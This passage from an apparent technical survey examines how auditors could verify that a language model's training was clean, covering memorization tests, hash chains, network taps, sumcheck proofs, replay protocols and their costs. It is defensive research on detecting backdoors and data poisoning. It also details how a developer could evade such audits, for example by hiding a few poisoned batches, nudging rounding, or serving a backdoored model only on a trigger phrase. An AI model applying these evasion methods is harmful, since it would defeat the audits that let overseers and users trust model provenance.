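If a model's loss is 3.2 on unseen text and 3.0 on the training text $d$, its memorization of $d$ is the difference, 0.2. Memorization fades only gradually as training continues. But when two different runs were joined after the ninth checkpoint, the later checkpoints showed no memorization of the text from before the join. Another test hid a jump between two checkpoints by filling the gap with weighted averages of the two. The loss curve looked normal, but the averaged checkpoints hadn't memorized the text they had supposedly been trained on.

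The same measure gives an upper limit on how much declared text a developer skipped. The auditor measures how much memorization of unseen texts changed across a segment and finds the value that separates the lowest 10% from the rest. Skipped texts should behave like unseen ones, so about 10% of them should also fall below this value. If only 2% of the declared texts do, the developer can have skipped at most about 0.02/0.10, or 20%, of the segment. In the experiments, this limit was accurate enough to distinguish a segment missing 5% of its text from a complete one.

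These tests add only 1.3% to the run's computation if the auditor samples 1% of the text, although retraining suspicious segments adds more. But Choi and colleagues say that their method misses small additions of data and can't detect inserted backdoors. Retraining a segment exposed an addition of 5%, but four poisoned batches, about as many as Souly and colleagues needed, would make up only 0.4% of a 1,000-step segment. To catch them, the auditor would have to choose the right segment and use a tight enough tolerance. The tests could also miss small direct edits to the weights, and a developer might hide a suspicious jump by temporarily using a lower learning rate than it reported. The tests work well against a wholly invented training run, but a developer may be able to plant a backdoor in a real run by falsifying only a few entries in its record.

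### Does the real history matter?

These methods try to establish what happened on the developer's computers, whereas a universal proof establishes the mathematical fact that the weights are the output of program $P$ on data $D$ with seed $r$. The proof would be valid even if the developer had trained the model on hidden machines and written a fictitious log, or had copied the weights from another company that had already done the same calculation.

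There is a good argument that this makes no difference to planted behaviour. Two models with identical weights have the same backdoors, however they were trained. If the developer fixed clean data and a harmless program before anyone knew the seed, only one set of weights is correct, and the developer could not have steered the result. Secretly training a poisoned model wouldn't help, because that model would have different weights. The developer couldn't easily invent a clean origin for those weights later, since committing to another corpus would give it a new public seed. If each of the $2^{256}$ possible seeds led to different weights, the chance of drawing one that led to the poisoned weights would be at most 1 in $2^{256}$.

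The equation $\theta = P(D, r)$ doesn't show the order in which the developer chose the inputs, so it holds even if the developer saw $r$ first and wrote $D$ to suit it. An auditor therefore needs to know when the developer fixed each input and how many runs it started before choosing one to release. The auditor doesn't need every detail of the history, such as which chips performed the calculation or whether the developer lost the original log and had to repeat the run.

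The full history matters for other purposes. A regulator that limits computing power needs to know about hidden runs, and investigators of a later incident may want the original checkpoints and to know who handled them. Physical evidence would also be a useful safeguard against flaws in the proof system. But the first argument seems right about excluding planted behaviour, provided that the proof is exact, it covers every step, and the commitments come before the seed. Relaxing any of these conditions makes some forgeries possible again.

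| Weakness in the check | Forgery that can survive |
|---|---|
| It tolerates small differences | Invented checkpoints placed close together, or a real run nudged slightly at every step |
| It covers only some steps | A mostly honest run with a few poisoned batches |
| The developer commits after training | Starting weights, a seed or data chosen to fit weights it already has |

A forger can combine these weaknesses. Choi and colleagues cite earlier work in which researchers forged transcripts for small networks to support false claims about what data the networks were trained on. Those forgeries met the looser standard of proof-of-learning. Fixing the data order in advance rules them out.

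Designers of cryptographic protocols often neglect timing. Luck and colleagues examined nine earlier systems for certifying models. Most either didn't specify when the audit data becomes known or trusted the developer's model or training data.

### Hash chains and network taps

No universal proof of a frontier run exists yet, so auditors would have to rely on samples. Evidence of when and where the developer computed something then becomes more valuable. A hash chain provides evidence about time. If $x_t$ is the record of step $t$, each link is

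$$c_t = H(c_{t-1} \,\|\, x_t)$$

As a toy example, let the hash $c_t$ be the last two digits of $3c_{t-1} + 7x_t$, starting from $c_0 = 10$. The records 12, 45 and 30 give the links 14, 57 and 81. If the developer later changes 45 to 46, the last two links become 64 and 02, so anyone who kept the original final link will notice the change.

A hash chain published only after training proves very little, because a computer can hash thousands of invented entries in a moment. The developer therefore has to publish links throughout the run, each showing that its entry existed by the time the link was published. If the training seed comes from a public beacon, entries that depend on the seed can't have existed before the beacon published it. This leaves the developer a limited time to produce each entry. The developer can still publish false entries on schedule, but has to commit to them before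 learning which ones the auditor will check.

Nguyen and colleagues use this order to reduce storage. After each pass over the data, the developer publishes a Merkle root of its checkpoints. A random number that didn't exist before then, such as the hash of the next block in a blockchain, determines which segments will be checked, and the developer deletes the rest. The researchers acknowledge that if the total number of checks is fixed and the selections become public one pass at a time, a cheater knows after the last selection that nobody will check the remaining steps. An auditor who divides pretraining into windows should therefore select steps from every window, including the last.

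Hashing all the weights after every step takes time, so Liu and Sharma record a smaller fingerprint. They multiply each weight matrix by a few fixed directions and hash the results. For a row of weights (2, 5, 1) and the direction (2/3, 2/3, 1/3), the result is 5. Changing any single weight changes this number, so a forger has to change at least two to keep it at 5, for example by using (3, 4, 1). With more directions, the forger must change more weights. The system relies on replaying randomly chosen updates to catch these wider changes.

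In a test on a model with 2 billion parameters, keeping this record slowed training by at most 19% and increased memory use by at most 11%. The practical version depends on a scrambled program that runs on the developer's own machines and signs the entries. Liu and Sharma assume that the developer can't alter the program, extract its code or imitate it. This is a strong assumption, since the developer physically controls the machines and has a strong motive to cheat. Liu and Sharma also allow for a zero-knowledge virtual machine, which is slower but doesn't require this trust.

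Network traffic can provide evidence of where training took place. Large models train on many machines that exchange gradients and weights at every step. In the blueprint by Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues, the auditor installs a passive network tap that copies this traffic and hashes it into a Merkle tree. If the communication software always sends the same bytes for the same inputs, the developer can rerun a step and prove that it produces the traffic the tap recorded. A cheaper version uses network cards with signed software, but anyone who can compromise that software or the supply chain could falsify the record.

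Neither version is ready for use. The bytes on the cable often represent partial sums instead of complete gradients, and their layout changes with the software's settings. Nobody has yet defined a stable way to match them to the training record. The tap would also have to hash at least 400 gigabits per second. It can't capture traffic between chips inside the same machine, and training spread over several data centres may use links that the auditor doesn't control.

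Even a perfect tap would record the gradients of a poisoned batch as accurately as those of a clean one. The auditor would discover the poison only by choosing that step to check and finding that the declared batch produces different traffic. Taps therefore help against invented runs, but they don't improve the odds of finding four poisoned batches among 100,000.

A tap on one cluster also can't reveal a second run on another. To detect such runs, Shavit proposes that chips save part of the weights in their memory at random moments and keep a hash of it. Inspectors would later examine randomly chosen chips and demand a training transcript for every hash they found. If a company owned 100,000 chips and each saved a snapshot about once every ten days, inspectors would need about 770 chip inspections a year for a 90% chance of discovering a run of $10^{25}$ operations within 30 days of its end.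 This could expose a poisoned frontier model that a company trained alongside a clean one. The proposal wouldn't cover small runs, such as brief fine-tuning on a few unregistered chips.

### From the final checkpoint to the model people use

A developer could carry out a clean run under full supervision, prove every step, and then release a different model. Liu and Sharma's verifier checks that the released weights match the fingerprints in the record. Their security analysis treats this attack separately from false training steps and includes a separate error bound for failures of the check.

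The weights from the last pretraining step are rarely the ones that customers use. Developers normally fine-tune the base model, then often quantize it, which means storing each weight with fewer bits so that the model needs less memory and runs faster. If $C_T$, $C_F$ and $C_Q$ are commitments to the pretrained, fine-tuned and quantized weights, the auditor needs evidence for every arrow in this chain:

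$$C_T \xrightarrow{\text{fine-tuning}} C_F \xrightarrow{\text{quantization}} C_Q \xrightarrow{\text{serving}} \text{answer}$$

Each proof has to start from the exact commitment where the previous one ended. Otherwise, a developer could give valid proofs for pretraining a clean model and fine-tuning a poisoned one. Joining the proofs is harder because existing proofs of fine-tuning use whole-number arithmetic, while the blueprint covers the rounded numbers that chips use in pretraining. The developer would also have to prove that it converted the weights correctly.

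Fine-tuning has its own data, program and random numbers, so the same five premises apply to it. Boisvert and colleagues planted their backdoors entirely during fine-tuning. If a developer combines the model with weights from elsewhere, for instance by merging it with another company's model, those weights also need a proven history.

Quantizing a model to compress it can change what it does. Suppose a model recommends a product when the sum of three contributions is positive. Contributions of 0.14, 0.14 and −0.26 sum to 0.02, so the model recommends the product. Rounding to one decimal place changes each contribution by only 0.04, but the sum of 0.1, 0.1 and −0.3 is −0.1, so the model no longer recommends it. Tests of the original model wouldn't reveal this change, so auditors should test the quantized version too.

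The freedom to choose how to round is a greater risk. If a dishonest developer can round each of 10 billion weights either up or down, it has $2^{10{,}000{,}000{,}000}$ possible models to choose from, and some of them may contain a useful backdoor. The developer therefore has to commit to an exact rounding rule before it learns the training seed, so that it can't try many rules and keep the most convenient one. Some methods also run the model on sample text to decide how to round, so auditors have to examine that text too. Once the developer has fixed the rule and any sample text, only one set of quantized weights is correct. Anyone with the original weights can repeat the calculation, which takes far less work than training.

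Users can compare published weights with $C_Q$, but customers who use the model through a website need proofs of inference for its answers. Generating these proofs is still far too slow for a busy service to provide one with every answer.

The provider could instead sign each answer together with its prompt and $C_Q$, and prove a few answers that customers select later. This would probably catch a provider that had replaced the model for everyone. But a provider could use the clean model for ordinary requests and switch to a backdoored one only when a prompt contains "copper lantern". Random checks would almost never select one of those answers. A customer who suspected a particular answer could still demand a proof for it if they had kept the signed copy.

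The proof also has to cover the complete input. Providers commonly add instructions that customers don't see, and one of these could tell the model to favour the provider's own products. The weights would still match $C_Q$ exactly. To rule this out, the provider would have to commit to its hidden instructions, let auditors read them and prove that it added nothing else to the customer's prompt.

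## What proving pretraining costs at frontier scale

Most of the computation in a proof of training goes to the gradient steps. Hashing a corpus or drawing a seed takes far less computation than training, but proving a single step takes far more than performing it. Estimates of the total for a frontier model range from a few per cent of the training budget to 500,000 times that budget, mainly because they cover proofs of different statements.

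### How a developer proves a training step

A training step consists mostly of matrix multiplications, and each entry of a matrix product is a long sum. Developers can prove such sums with the sumcheck protocol. Suppose a developer claims that multiplying the lists (1, 2, 3, 4) and (5, 6, 7, 8) entry by entry and adding up the results gives 70. If two bits $x$ and $y$ number the four positions from (0, 0) to (1, 1), the formulas $1 + 2x + y$ and $5 + 2x + y$ reproduce the two lists. The claim is then that

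$$f(x, y) = (1 + 2x + y)(5 + 2x + y)$$

adds up to 70 over the four positions.

The developer first sums $f$ over $y$ only and sends the auditor the result, $g(x) = 17 + 28x + 8x^2$. The auditor checks that $g(0) + g(1) = 17 + 53 = 70$, picks a random number for $x$, say 3, and computes $g(3) = 173$. The developer puts $x = 3$ into $f$ and sends $h(y) = 77 + 18y + y^2$. The auditor checks that $h(0) + h(1) = 77 + 96 = 173$, picks $y = 5$ and computes $h(5) = 192$. Finally, the auditor needs the values of the two original formulas at (3, 5), which are 12 and 16. Their product is 192, so the claim passes.

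If the developer had claimed 71, it would have had to send a false $g$, such as $17 + 29x + 8x^2$. At $x = 3$ this gives 176 instead of 173, so the developer would have to defend another false claim in the next round, and the last check would expose it. The false $g$ can match the true one at no more than two of the roughly $2^{254}$ numbers the auditor picks from in a system like that of Liao and colleagues.

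Each round halves the number of terms, so a sum of 16,384 terms takes 14 rounds. The auditor picks random numbers that combine all the rows and columns into one sum, much as the random vector does in Freivalds' algorithm, so the developer doesn't need a separate sumcheck for every entry of a matrix. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) states that the developer's work then grows in proportion to the number of entries in the matrices. Two 16,384 by 16,384 matrices have about 268 million entries each, whereas computing their product takes 4.4 trillion multiplications.

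The auditor isn't allowed to see the lists, so the developer commits to them beforehand, using a polynomial commitment that lets it prove the value of each formula at any point. A Merkle root would only let it prove the entries at a list's own positions, and (3, 5) isn't one of them.

In *A Survey of Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Machine Learning*, Peng, Zhao and colleagues (2025) note that sumcheck suits neural networks because they consist of layers. The developer starts at the output and turns a claim about each layer's output into a claim about its input, until only claims about committed data remain.

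Sumcheck handles addition and multiplication, but a language model also needs functions such as exponentials. For these, the developer and the auditor agree on a table of all valid pairs of inputs and outputs, and the developer proves that every pair it used is in the table. Suppose the numbers 2, 5 and 9 stand for the three valid pairs, and the model used 5, 9 and 5. For a random number $\beta$, the developer proves that

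$$\frac{1}{\beta + 5} + \frac{1}{\beta + 9} + \frac{1}{\beta + 5} = \frac{0}{\beta + 2} + \frac{2}{\beta + 5} + \frac{1}{\beta + 9}$$

The numerators on the right count how often the model used each pair. If the developer had inserted an invalid 6, the left side would contain $1/(\beta + 6)$, and the two sides could be equal only for a few unlucky values of $\beta$.

These tables can become too large to use. Liao and colleagues split each input to an exponential into five digits, look up each digit separately and multiply the results, which works because $e^{a+b} = e^a e^b$. Five tables of 65,536 entries each then replace one table of $2^{80}$ entries. Sun and colleagues avoid tables for ReLU. The developer supplies the sign and absolute value of each number, and algebraic checks confirm that both the function and its gradient were computed correctly.

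Abbaszadeh and colleagues use recursion to fold all the steps into one proof. This works because checking a proof is itself a short computation, which the developer can prove like any other. The final proof is 1.63 megabytes, and the auditor can check it in 130 milliseconds, so the difficulty at frontier scale is the time the developer needs to produce the proof rather than its size.

### Measured costs

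The table lists measured results for training. The developers of the language models in it used LoRA fine-tuning, which leaves the original weights unchanged.

| Source | Model | Time to prove | Size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Garg and colleagues | Logistic regression, 1,024 features | 70 minutes for the whole run | Under 350 MB |
| Sun and colleagues | 8-layer network, 10 million parameters | Under 1 second per step | – |
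| Abbaszadeh and colleagues | VGG-11, 10 million parameters | 15 minutes per step | 1.63 MB |
| Liao and colleagues | OPT-13B with LoRA | 249 seconds per step, plus 554 for commitments | 233 MB of commitments |
| Akgül and colleagues | Language model of unstated size with LoRA | 17 to 31 seconds per step | 4 to 6 MB |

Garg and colleagues' proof took about 4,200 times as long as the training, which took a second. The times for the two 10-million-parameter networks aren't directly comparable, because the networks differ and Abbaszadeh and colleagues' time includes the recursion. *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* notes that Abbaszadeh and colleagues used a simplified VGG-11, smaller than the original.

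OPT-13B is by far the largest model of known size in the table, but each of its steps used only one text. Pretraining is also harder to prove than LoRA, because the developer has to prove a gradient for every weight, and every weight changes at every step. With LoRA, the developer can commit to the original weights once and reuse that commitment for the whole run.

Proving takes less time per token when batches are larger. Xia and colleagues remeasured Liao and colleagues' system in November 2026, using a LLaMA-2 model with 7 billion parameters. The time per token fell from 0.59 to 0.12 seconds as the input grew from 64 to 2,048 tokens, partly because opening the commitments to the fixed weights took about 11.5 seconds regardless of input length.

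They also report that the proof for 2,048 tokens took 253 seconds, 11,100 times as long as the plain training step, although they quote a ratio of only about 1,000 from the original measurements. The higher ratio implies a plain step of 23 milliseconds. An A100 chip needs at least 0.18 seconds for a full step of that size, even at its theoretical top speed, so the plain timing must have covered only part of the model, perhaps a single layer. If the proof covered the same part, the ratio is right, but proving a full step would take much longer than 253 seconds. If the proof covered the whole model, the ratio is much too high.

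Memory is another limit. One step with the 13-billion-parameter LLaMA-2 used 56 gigabytes at its peak, which is too much for a 40-gigabyte chip, but it ran on an 80-gigabyte chip in 327 seconds. The system works through the layers one at a time, and the memory it allocates for the 7-billion-parameter model adds up to 2.9 terabytes in total across the layers.

Proofs of inference have become much faster. In their review, Xia and colleagues list a system from the company Attestable that uses 8-bit integers and proves 53 tokens per second for Gemma 4 31B on a single H100. The earlier system zkLLM needed 0.39 seconds per token for a model with 13 billion parameters, so Attestable's is about 20 times as fast on a model more than twice the size. The review lists no training system with comparable speed.

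Speeding up one part of a proof often reduces the total time only a little. One of the systems in the review made sumcheck eight times as fast on graphics chips, but the whole proof only 1.3 to 1.6 times as fast, because the commitments then took up most of the time. Xia and colleagues made four changes to zkLLM, which reduced the total from 29.1 to 29.0 seconds. They also found that, with the public code they were using, the proof still passed after they altered the model's weights. A fast prototype may therefore leave out work that a secure system would have to do.

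### Two estimates for a frontier run

Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues cite an overhead of about 500,000 times the cost of training, which they attribute to *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025). For a \$100 million run, the overhead would be \$50 trillion. They estimate that their own blueprint would add 2 to 10%, or \$2 million to \$10 million.

The higher estimate is for proofs of every operation in whole-number arithmetic, whereas the blueprint requires proofs of only a tiny sample of operations in the chips' own rounded arithmetic. Most of the 2 to 10% goes to making the chips deterministic, which costs \$1.6 million to \$8.2 million, and hashing the intermediate results, which costs another \$0.5 million to \$1.5 million. The planned proofs cost about \$0.3 million.

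A universal proof in whole-number arithmetic may now cost less than \$50 trillion. At the overhead found in the LoRA measurements, 1,000 to 11,000 times, it would cost \$100 billion to \$1.1 trillion. Attestable's speed suggests an even lower figure. Llama 3.1 405B, the model on which the blueprint's prices are based, took about $3.8 \times 10^{25}$ operations to train, or 15.6 trillion tokens at roughly six operations per parameter per token. If a developer could prove training as fast per parameter as Attestable proves inference, with the backward pass taking twice as long as the forward pass, the proof would take about 3.2 billion chip-hours, or \$6.4 billion at \$2 an hour.

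The proof would cost roughly 64 times as much as the training, and even that would require the developer to pretrain the model in whole-number arithmetic. This estimate is a very rough extrapolation from a different task.

### The blueprint's prices

Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues price their proofs for a run of 100,000 steps at the scale of Llama 3.1 405B, with a budget of \$100 million. Their example audit costs \$326,000, or about 0.33% of the budget. It consists of 10,000 checks of a single operation at \$12 each, 500 checks of one layer's forward or backward pass at \$60, 100 checks of six consecutive layers at \$360, and 10 checks of a full step at \$14,000.

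The proof of a full step contains about $2.6 \times 10^{13}$ constraints, more than 99% of which check multiplications and additions. A cluster of 1,024 chips that handles a billion constraints per second would need about seven hours to prove the step. At \$2 per chip-hour, this would cost about \$14,000.

This audit is too sparse to exclude a backdoor. Even if all 10,610 checks fell on different steps and caught every bad step they covered, a developer with four bad steps would escape detection 64% of the time. Full checks of 1,000 steps would cost \$14 million, or 14% of the training budget, which is more than the 2 to 10% that Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues give for the whole system. Checking all 100,000 steps would cost \$1.4 billion, or 14 times the training budget, and would take about five years on 16,384 chips, as many as Meta used to train the model.

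These full-step proofs still check only a sample of the entries in each result. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate that a proof without sampling would require $5.5 \times 10^{18}$ constraints per step. At the same speed and price, that would cost about \$3 billion per step and \$300 trillion for the run.

Their figures don't agree with each other, however. They state that sampling reduces the work by a factor of 82,000, but dividing their total without sampling by their total with sampling gives about 210,000. The size of the model implies a third value. Training requires about three multiplications per parameter and token, one in the forward pass and two in the backward pass. With 405 billion parameters, 2,048 tokens and 90 constraints per multiplication, this gives

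$$3 \times 405 \times 10^9 \times 2{,}048 \times 90 \approx 2.2 \times 10^{17}$$

constraints. Sampling then saves a factor of only about 8,500, and a step without sampling costs about \$120 million instead of \$3 billion. The total for 100,000 steps would be \$12 trillion.

A bigger problem for the estimate is that its 2,048 tokens are only one microbatch, a small part of the batch a developer uses for each step. If 15.6 trillion tokens are spread over 100,000 steps, each step has about 156 million tokens, or 76,000 microbatches. Proving all of them for a single step would cost about \$1.1 billion, even with sampled entries. The auditor could check one randomly chosen microbatch per step for \$14,000 per step, but would miss poison in any of the others. The \$1.4 billion for checking every step would therefore cover only one token in 76,000.

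| What the developer proves | Estimated cost |
|---|---|
| The blueprint's example audit | \$326,000 |
| One microbatch in each of 1,000 steps, with sampled entries | \$14 million |
| One microbatch in every step, with sampled entries | \$1.4 billion |
| Every operation for one microbatch in every step | \$12 trillion |
| Every operation in the run, in the chips' own arithmetic | About \$$10^{18}$ |
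| Every operation in the run, in whole-number arithmetic | \$6.4 billion to \$50 trillion |

Proving every operation in the chips' own arithmetic takes so much computation because sumcheck, like Freivalds' algorithm, fails on rounded numbers. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues expect that a version of sumcheck that tolerates rounding errors would cut the largest part of this computation by a factor of 10 to 100. They also hope to reduce the 90 constraints per multiplication to between 30 and 50.

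The blueprint's cost estimates are all projections. Its designers measured the slowdown from deterministic training on a model with 7 billion parameters, but not the speed of the proofs. They say that a rate of a million constraints per second per chip may be optimistic, and that a multiplication might need 50 to 150 constraints. In June 2026, they still considered proving backpropagation in the chips' own arithmetic an open problem, even for a model with a million parameters. Liang and colleagues say that proving every backward pass of a large language model is impractical with current techniques.

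### Mixture-of-experts models and generated text

The blueprint gives costs for a dense model. Kimi K2, a mixture of experts, has about a trillion parameters but uses only 32 billion of them for each token. According to Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues, the cost of a proof depends mainly on the parameters in use, so proving a step of Kimi K2 would cost much less than proving a step of a dense model with a trillion parameters. It would cost more than proving a step of a dense model with 32 billion, because each sampled result can depend on eight experts and the developer has to prove all eight experts' calculations.

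The developer also has to commit to the choice of experts for every token and prove that the chosen experts had the highest scores. This requires a fixed rule for ties, since a different choice would send the token through different weights. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues haven't yet designed the sampling for mixture-of-experts models, so they don't estimate the overhead.

If a model wrote some of the training text, proving the inference that produced it adds to the cost. At Attestable's speed, proving that a model with 31 billion parameters wrote a trillion tokens would take about 5.2 million chip-hours and cost \$10 million. At zkLLM's speed, proving the same number of tokens would cost about \$220 million, even for a smaller model with 13 billion parameters. Auditors could save most of this money by checking a random sample of the texts, but they would probably miss a few hundred forged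 ones.

If the auditors are allowed to see the text and the model that generated it, they can generate the text again and compare the two versions. This requires deterministic software and about as much computation as the developer used to generate the text, but no cryptography.

### Which requirements cost the most

The commitments are among the cheapest requirements. A corpus of 15.6 trillion tokens takes up about 62 terabytes at four bytes per token, which a few ordinary servers can hash within days. The program and the final weights are much smaller. A public beacon supplies the seed at almost no cost. Checking the initial weights also costs almost nothing if the architecture is public, but if the architecture is secret, the four-day proof on 1,024 chips would cost about \$180,000.

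Proving the link between the final checkpoint and the released model also takes little computation if the developer publishes the weights, but it takes more if the provider has to supply proofs of inference.

A content audit costs much more with human readers than with a classifier. A classifier with 7 billion parameters needs about two operations per parameter for each token, so running it over the whole corpus would take 0.6% of the computation used for training, or about \$600,000. For a 99% chance of drawing at least one of 250 poisoned documents from a corpus of this size, human auditors would need a random sample of about 290 million documents of 1,000 tokens each. At one minute per document and \$30 an hour, reading them would cost about \$140 million, more than the training run.

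Cryptography adds to this cost only if the auditors aren't allowed to see the corpus. Proving the verdicts of a classifier with 31 billion parameters would cost about \$160 million at Attestable's speed, compared with less than \$3 million for running the same classifier without proofs.

| Requirement | Rough cost for a \$100 million run |
|---|---|
| Public seed | Almost nothing |
| Commitments to the data, program and published weights | A few thousand dollars |
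| Initial weights that follow from the seed | Almost nothing, or \$180,000 with a secret architecture |
| Automated content audit by a trusted auditor | \$600,000 to \$3 million |
| Deterministic training, hashing and the example audit | \$2 million to \$10 million |
| Human reading of a random sample | \$140 million |
| Universal proof of every step | \$6.4 billion or more |

The table leaves out the review of the training program, whose cost depends mainly on how many experts the developer allows to read it. With \$15 million, a developer could probably pay for that review and everything in the table except the human reading and the universal proof. It would still prove only a tiny fraction of its gradient steps, and auditors would need other evidence about the rest.

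## Cheaper substitutes for a full proof

A universal proof of pretraining would cost dozens of times as much as the training, so auditors have reason to look for cheaper evidence. The most obvious option is to repeat the training and check whether it produces the same weights. Auditors could also repeat only part of the work, rely on chips that sign a record of what they have run, or accept a proof of something weaker than training. Each substitute requires trusting somebody, and most of them mainly support the premise about the training steps.

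### Repeating the run

A developer could give an auditor its corpus, program and seed, and the auditor could train the model again. If the two sets of weights have the same hash, the auditor knows that the developer computed every step as declared. For a \$100 million run, retraining would cost roughly another \$100 million. Everybody else would also have to trust the auditor, and the developer would have to hand over its most valuable secrets.

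If the hashes differ, either side could be at fault. *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* settles such disputes with a binary search. The developer and the auditor each build a Merkle tree of their checkpoints, then compare the two trees from the root down. With 100,000 checkpoints, they find the first one that differs in about 17 comparisons. They agree on the checkpoint before it, so a judge only has to repeat the training between those two. A developer that refuses to reveal part of its tree fails the audit.

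The researchers tested their method on three types of Nvidia chip by training an image classifier with 23 million parameters and fine-tuning a version of GPT-2 with 117 million. The auditor copied the developer's logged rounding decisions, so their weights matched exactly. Training took the developer 1.2 to 1.4 times as long as usual, and the auditor 1.3 to 1.7 times. For GPT-2, the rounding log took up about 20 megabytes per step, but the auditor needed only about 20 of its entries.

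If a dishonest developer knows which chip the auditor will use, it can look for places where it is free to choose the rounding direction. Twenty such places allow about a million different models, all of which would pass the audit. The developer can't use this to insert a backdoor of its own design, but it can train several of these models and release the one it likes best.

### Settling a dispute with one operation

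In refereed delegation, a client hires at least two trainers to run the same program, and a referee with little computing power decides who is right if their results differ. *Verde* (Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues, 2025) adapts this method to neural networks. Its referee has to repeat only a single operation within a training step, such as a matrix multiplication.

Suppose two trainers disagree about the result of 100,000 steps. Each sends the referee 100 hashes, one for every 1,000 steps. They rerun the first block of 1,000 steps where their hashes differ, with a hash every 10 steps, and then rerun the first disputed block of 10 with a hash after every step. This identifies the first disputed step after repeating about 1% of the run.

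Each trainer then lists every operation in that step, with hashes of its inputs and outputs, and the referee finds the first difference between the lists. If the trainers disagree about which operation comes next, the referee consults the program. If they disagree about an input, the referee checks where it came from. If they agree on the operation and its inputs but not on the output, the referee runs the operation itself. Arun and colleagues estimate that this takes about a hundredth of the computing resources needed to run the model.

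The referee accepts the correct result if at least one trainer is honest, but will accept a false result if all of them collude. This is a serious limitation for frontier pretraining, because only a few organisations could act as the second trainer, and most of them compete with the developer.

Arun and colleagues don't need a rounding log, because their software library, RepOps, makes every chip add numbers in the same order. RepOps increased the time to train a Llama model with a billion parameters by 67% on an A100 chip and by 374% on an older T4. If a \$100 million run also took 67% longer, two trainers would cost \$334 million in total. But the team measured single chips working in 32-bit arithmetic, whereas frontier developers use thousands of chips and usually lower precision.

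The protocol of Yao and colleagues, which tolerates small numerical differences, makes a result final unless somebody challenges it within a set period. If somebody does, the two sides narrow the dispute down to one operation, and a committee may vote on whether its output is within the measured tolerance. This is practical for a single answer, which a challenger can quickly recompute. For pretraining, the period would have to be long enough for a challenger to repeat months of work.

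All these protocols assume that the inputs are right. In *Verde*, the client specifies the data, the program and the initial weights. If the developer specifies them instead, an honest second trainer will reproduce a backdoor that comes from a poisoned corpus.

### Open pretraining

If a developer publishes everything, anyone with enough chips can repeat its work. The open models OLMo, Apertus, Marin and Pythia come with their training data and recipes. However, *OPEN-1B* (Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues, 2026) points out that outsiders who follow these recipes will get slightly different weights, so an auditor can't demand an exact match.

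Donaghy and colleagues at Gensyn, the company behind RepOps, released OPEN-1B in September 2026. They trained the 1.6-billion-parameter model on 400 billion tokens and published the pretraining data, the training code, a hash for each of the 80,957 steps and a checkpoint every 100 steps. An auditor can load a checkpoint on a Mac or a consumer graphics card, repeat the training steps that follow and compare the results with the published hashes, which should match exactly.

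Fixing the order of additions wasn't enough, because some chips round only the final result of $a \times b + c$, while others round the product first as well. With two significant digits, $1.3 \times 1.7 + 0.045$ gives 2.3 with one rounding and 2.2 with two. The team therefore made every chip round twice. They also standardised how chips handle numbers very close to zero, and replaced the chips' random number generators with one whose output depends only on the seed and the position in the sequence. They fixed the order in which 48 chips combined their gradients, so that one chip could later reproduce the same sum.

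Training that was reproducible on any hardware ran about five times as slowly as training with ordinary optimised software on the same chips. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues found that determinism on a single type of chip slowed training far less, so a frontier developer would probably ask its auditors to use the same type of chip it trained on.

Replaying all of OPEN-1B on a single H100 would take about 2.4 years and cost \$42,000 at \$2 an hour. Donaghy and colleagues propose dividing the work among volunteers. A convenient unit is the 100-step segment between two checkpoints, which takes about a day to replay on an H100. The run has about 810 of these segments. If volunteers picked segments at random, they would need about 5,900 replays on average to cover them all. Other people would have to trust the volunteers' reports or replay the segments themselves, because a volunteer could copy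 the published hashes without replaying anything.

Replaying a step checks every number in it, whereas the blueprint's proofs check only a sample. If Gensyn had secretly trained on a poisoned batch, replaying that step would reveal it. But Donaghy and colleagues call RepOps proprietary, so auditors have to check Gensyn's run with Gensyn's software unless they write their own version.

They also write that an auditor can be "absolutely certain which biases may be present" in the model. That is too strong, because knowing which texts a model trained on doesn't tell an auditor everything it learned from them. The corpus comes from four public collections compiled by others, and Gensyn applied only three more filters, so auditors can compare it with the originals and look for additions. This comparison would miss pages that outsiders poisoned earlier, because they would be in both versions.

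The training seed was 42, which programmers often choose out of habit. This makes it less likely that Gensyn searched for a useful seed, but anyone preparing the data could have guessed the seed in advance. Taking the seed from a public beacon would have prevented that.

### Recomputing only the last layers

An auditor can also save work by repeating only part of each training step. *Pots* (Seddik, Souihi and colleagues, 2025) calls its version Proof-of-Training-Steps. The auditor starts from the weights before the step and runs the declared batch through the whole model, but updates only the last layers. If the updated weights differ too much from the developer's weights for those layers, the auditor rejects the step.

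The auditor can stop the backward pass after a few layers, so checking a step needs little more than a third of the computation used for training. This fits the team's measurements, in which checking was up to three times as fast as training.

The tests covered four models with 0.5 to 1.5 billion parameters. The attacker secretly replaced at least 10% of a fine-tuning batch with examples that taught the model to refuse harmless requests or answer harmful ones. With 10% poison, a single training step made a Llama model refuse 56% of harmless requests that contained the trigger. Recomputing only the output layer revealed this amount of poison in three of the four models. For the Llama model, it revealed the poison only when at least 50% of the batch was poisoned, although recomputing a few more layers helped.

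Ten per cent is more than 60,000 times the share of poison that Souly and colleagues needed to plant a backdoor in their largest model. Comparing single batches is fairer. Seddik and colleagues used batches of 16,384 tokens, so 10% was about 1,640 tokens, roughly the length of one of Souly and colleagues' 250 poisoned documents. In a pretraining batch of a million tokens, the same document would make up 0.17%. The experiments don't show whether the method would detect a share that small.

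Whether the auditor can detect undeclared data depends on how large a difference the auditor tolerates. Seddik and colleagues set this limit by measuring how much honest runs vary, assuming both sides use identical hardware. If the arithmetic were reproducible bit for bit, the auditor could reject any difference, and even one undeclared document would almost certainly show up in the output layer.

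Exact arithmetic wouldn't stop a developer from editing the earlier layers, which the auditor never recomputes. The developer could update the last layers as declared, then change an earlier one. At the next step, the auditor would start from the edited weights and get matching results. The auditor could sometimes check an early layer, but this requires an almost complete backward pass, which would remove most of the saving in computation. The developer could also put poisoned data in the declared batch, and the auditor would compute the same poisoned update.

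### Attested hardware

A trusted execution environment, or enclave, is an isolated part of a computer that the rest of its software can't read or alter. When a program starts in an enclave, the hardware signs a measurement of the program, which anyone can check against the manufacturer's records, a process called attestation. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes a system that combines an enclave on the main processor with a protected graphics chip. Each provides a report for the verifier, and the hardware encrypts data passing between them. According to Nvidia, each graphics chip has a private signing key built in during manufacture.

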